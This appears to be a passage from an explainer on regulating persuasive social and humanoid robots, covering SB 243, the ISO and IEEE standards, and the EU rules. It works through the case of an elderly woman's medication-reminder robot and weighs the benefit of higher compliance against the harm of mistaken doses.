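SB 243 exempts a standalone smart speaker if it neither maintains a relationship across conversations nor produces replies that are likely to provoke an emotional response. This is a sensible test because it depends on the device's behavior rather than its appearance. A speaker that only announces the weather is exempt, but one that remembers yesterday's conversation and asks a lonely user about it probably isn't.

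### Technical standards

International standards for robots deal mostly with physical injury. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers the safety of personal care robots. Many humanoids fall over if they lose power, and an ISO group has been working on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. Neither standard would cover how persuasive a robot's voice should be.

IEEE, an engineering association, published standard 7014 in 2024 on the ethics of "emulated empathy", in which a system detects people's emotions or responds as if it understood them. In 2025, an IEEE study group on humanoid robots recommended that new standards cover how these robots interact with people. Such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but they can give regulators and buyers specific criteria to check.

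### A robot that reminds someone to take medicine

Consider Ruth, who is 82, lives alone and has a small robot that reminds her to take a tablet twice a day. Her doctor and family bought it because they want her to comply. The norms would change the robot in different ways:

| Norm | What it would require | Likely effect on whether Ruth takes her tablets |
|---|---|---|
| No gender cues | An ambiguous voice and a neutral name | Probably little |
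| User choice | Ruth picks the voice and can change it | Probably little, though she may like the robot more |
| Breaking stereotypes | A male-presenting carer, for example | Probably little |
| Looks that match ability | No nurse's uniform, and no eyes without a camera | Possibly less reliance on it for medical advice |
| Less human likeness | A talking pillbox without a face | Probably little |
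| Animal-like form | A furry body and a friendly face | Unknown |
| Disclosure | A statement that it is AI, with reminders | Probably little |

In the EU, Article 50 would require disclosure if the robot runs on AI and can respond to Ruth, but not if it is a simple timer that plays a recording. The Chinese measures and California's law would probably apply only if it also kept her company. Recital 29 protects lawful medical practices from the EU's manipulation bans, for example when patients have given explicit consent, but Ruth's family shouldn't treat that as permission to trick her.

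More compliance is good for Ruth only when the robot is right. Suppose it is wrong in one reminder out of 200, because she has already taken the tablet and its sensor missed this. If a more persuasive design raised her compliance from 80% to 90%, she would take about 73 more correct doses a year and 0.37 extra doses by mistake, or roughly one mistaken dose every three years. In general, extra compliance does more good than harm if:

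harm of a mistaken dose / benefit of a correct dose < (1 − error rate) / error rate

With an error rate of 0.5%, the right-hand side is 0.995 / 0.005 = 199. The persuasive design is worth having unless a mistaken dose does at least 199 times as much harm as a correct dose does good. We can probably assume the harm is smaller than that for a vitamin tablet, but not for insulin. At an error rate of 5%, the threshold falls to 19.

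A better design would raise compliance mainly when the robot is right. The robot could show Ruth that the morning compartment is still full, so she can check before she takes anything. None of the norms in the table requires this, though it would probably protect her more than changing the robot's voice or face.

Ruth may also have a good reason to refuse a correct reminder, such as dizziness caused by the tablets. The obedience experiments suggest that she might well give in if the robot kept insisting. The robot should ask why she is refusing, repeat the reminder at most once, and then offer to call her pharmacist. If she has agreed in advance, it could also tell her daughter that she missed a dose. This would return the decision to people who can ask about the dizziness and change the prescription.
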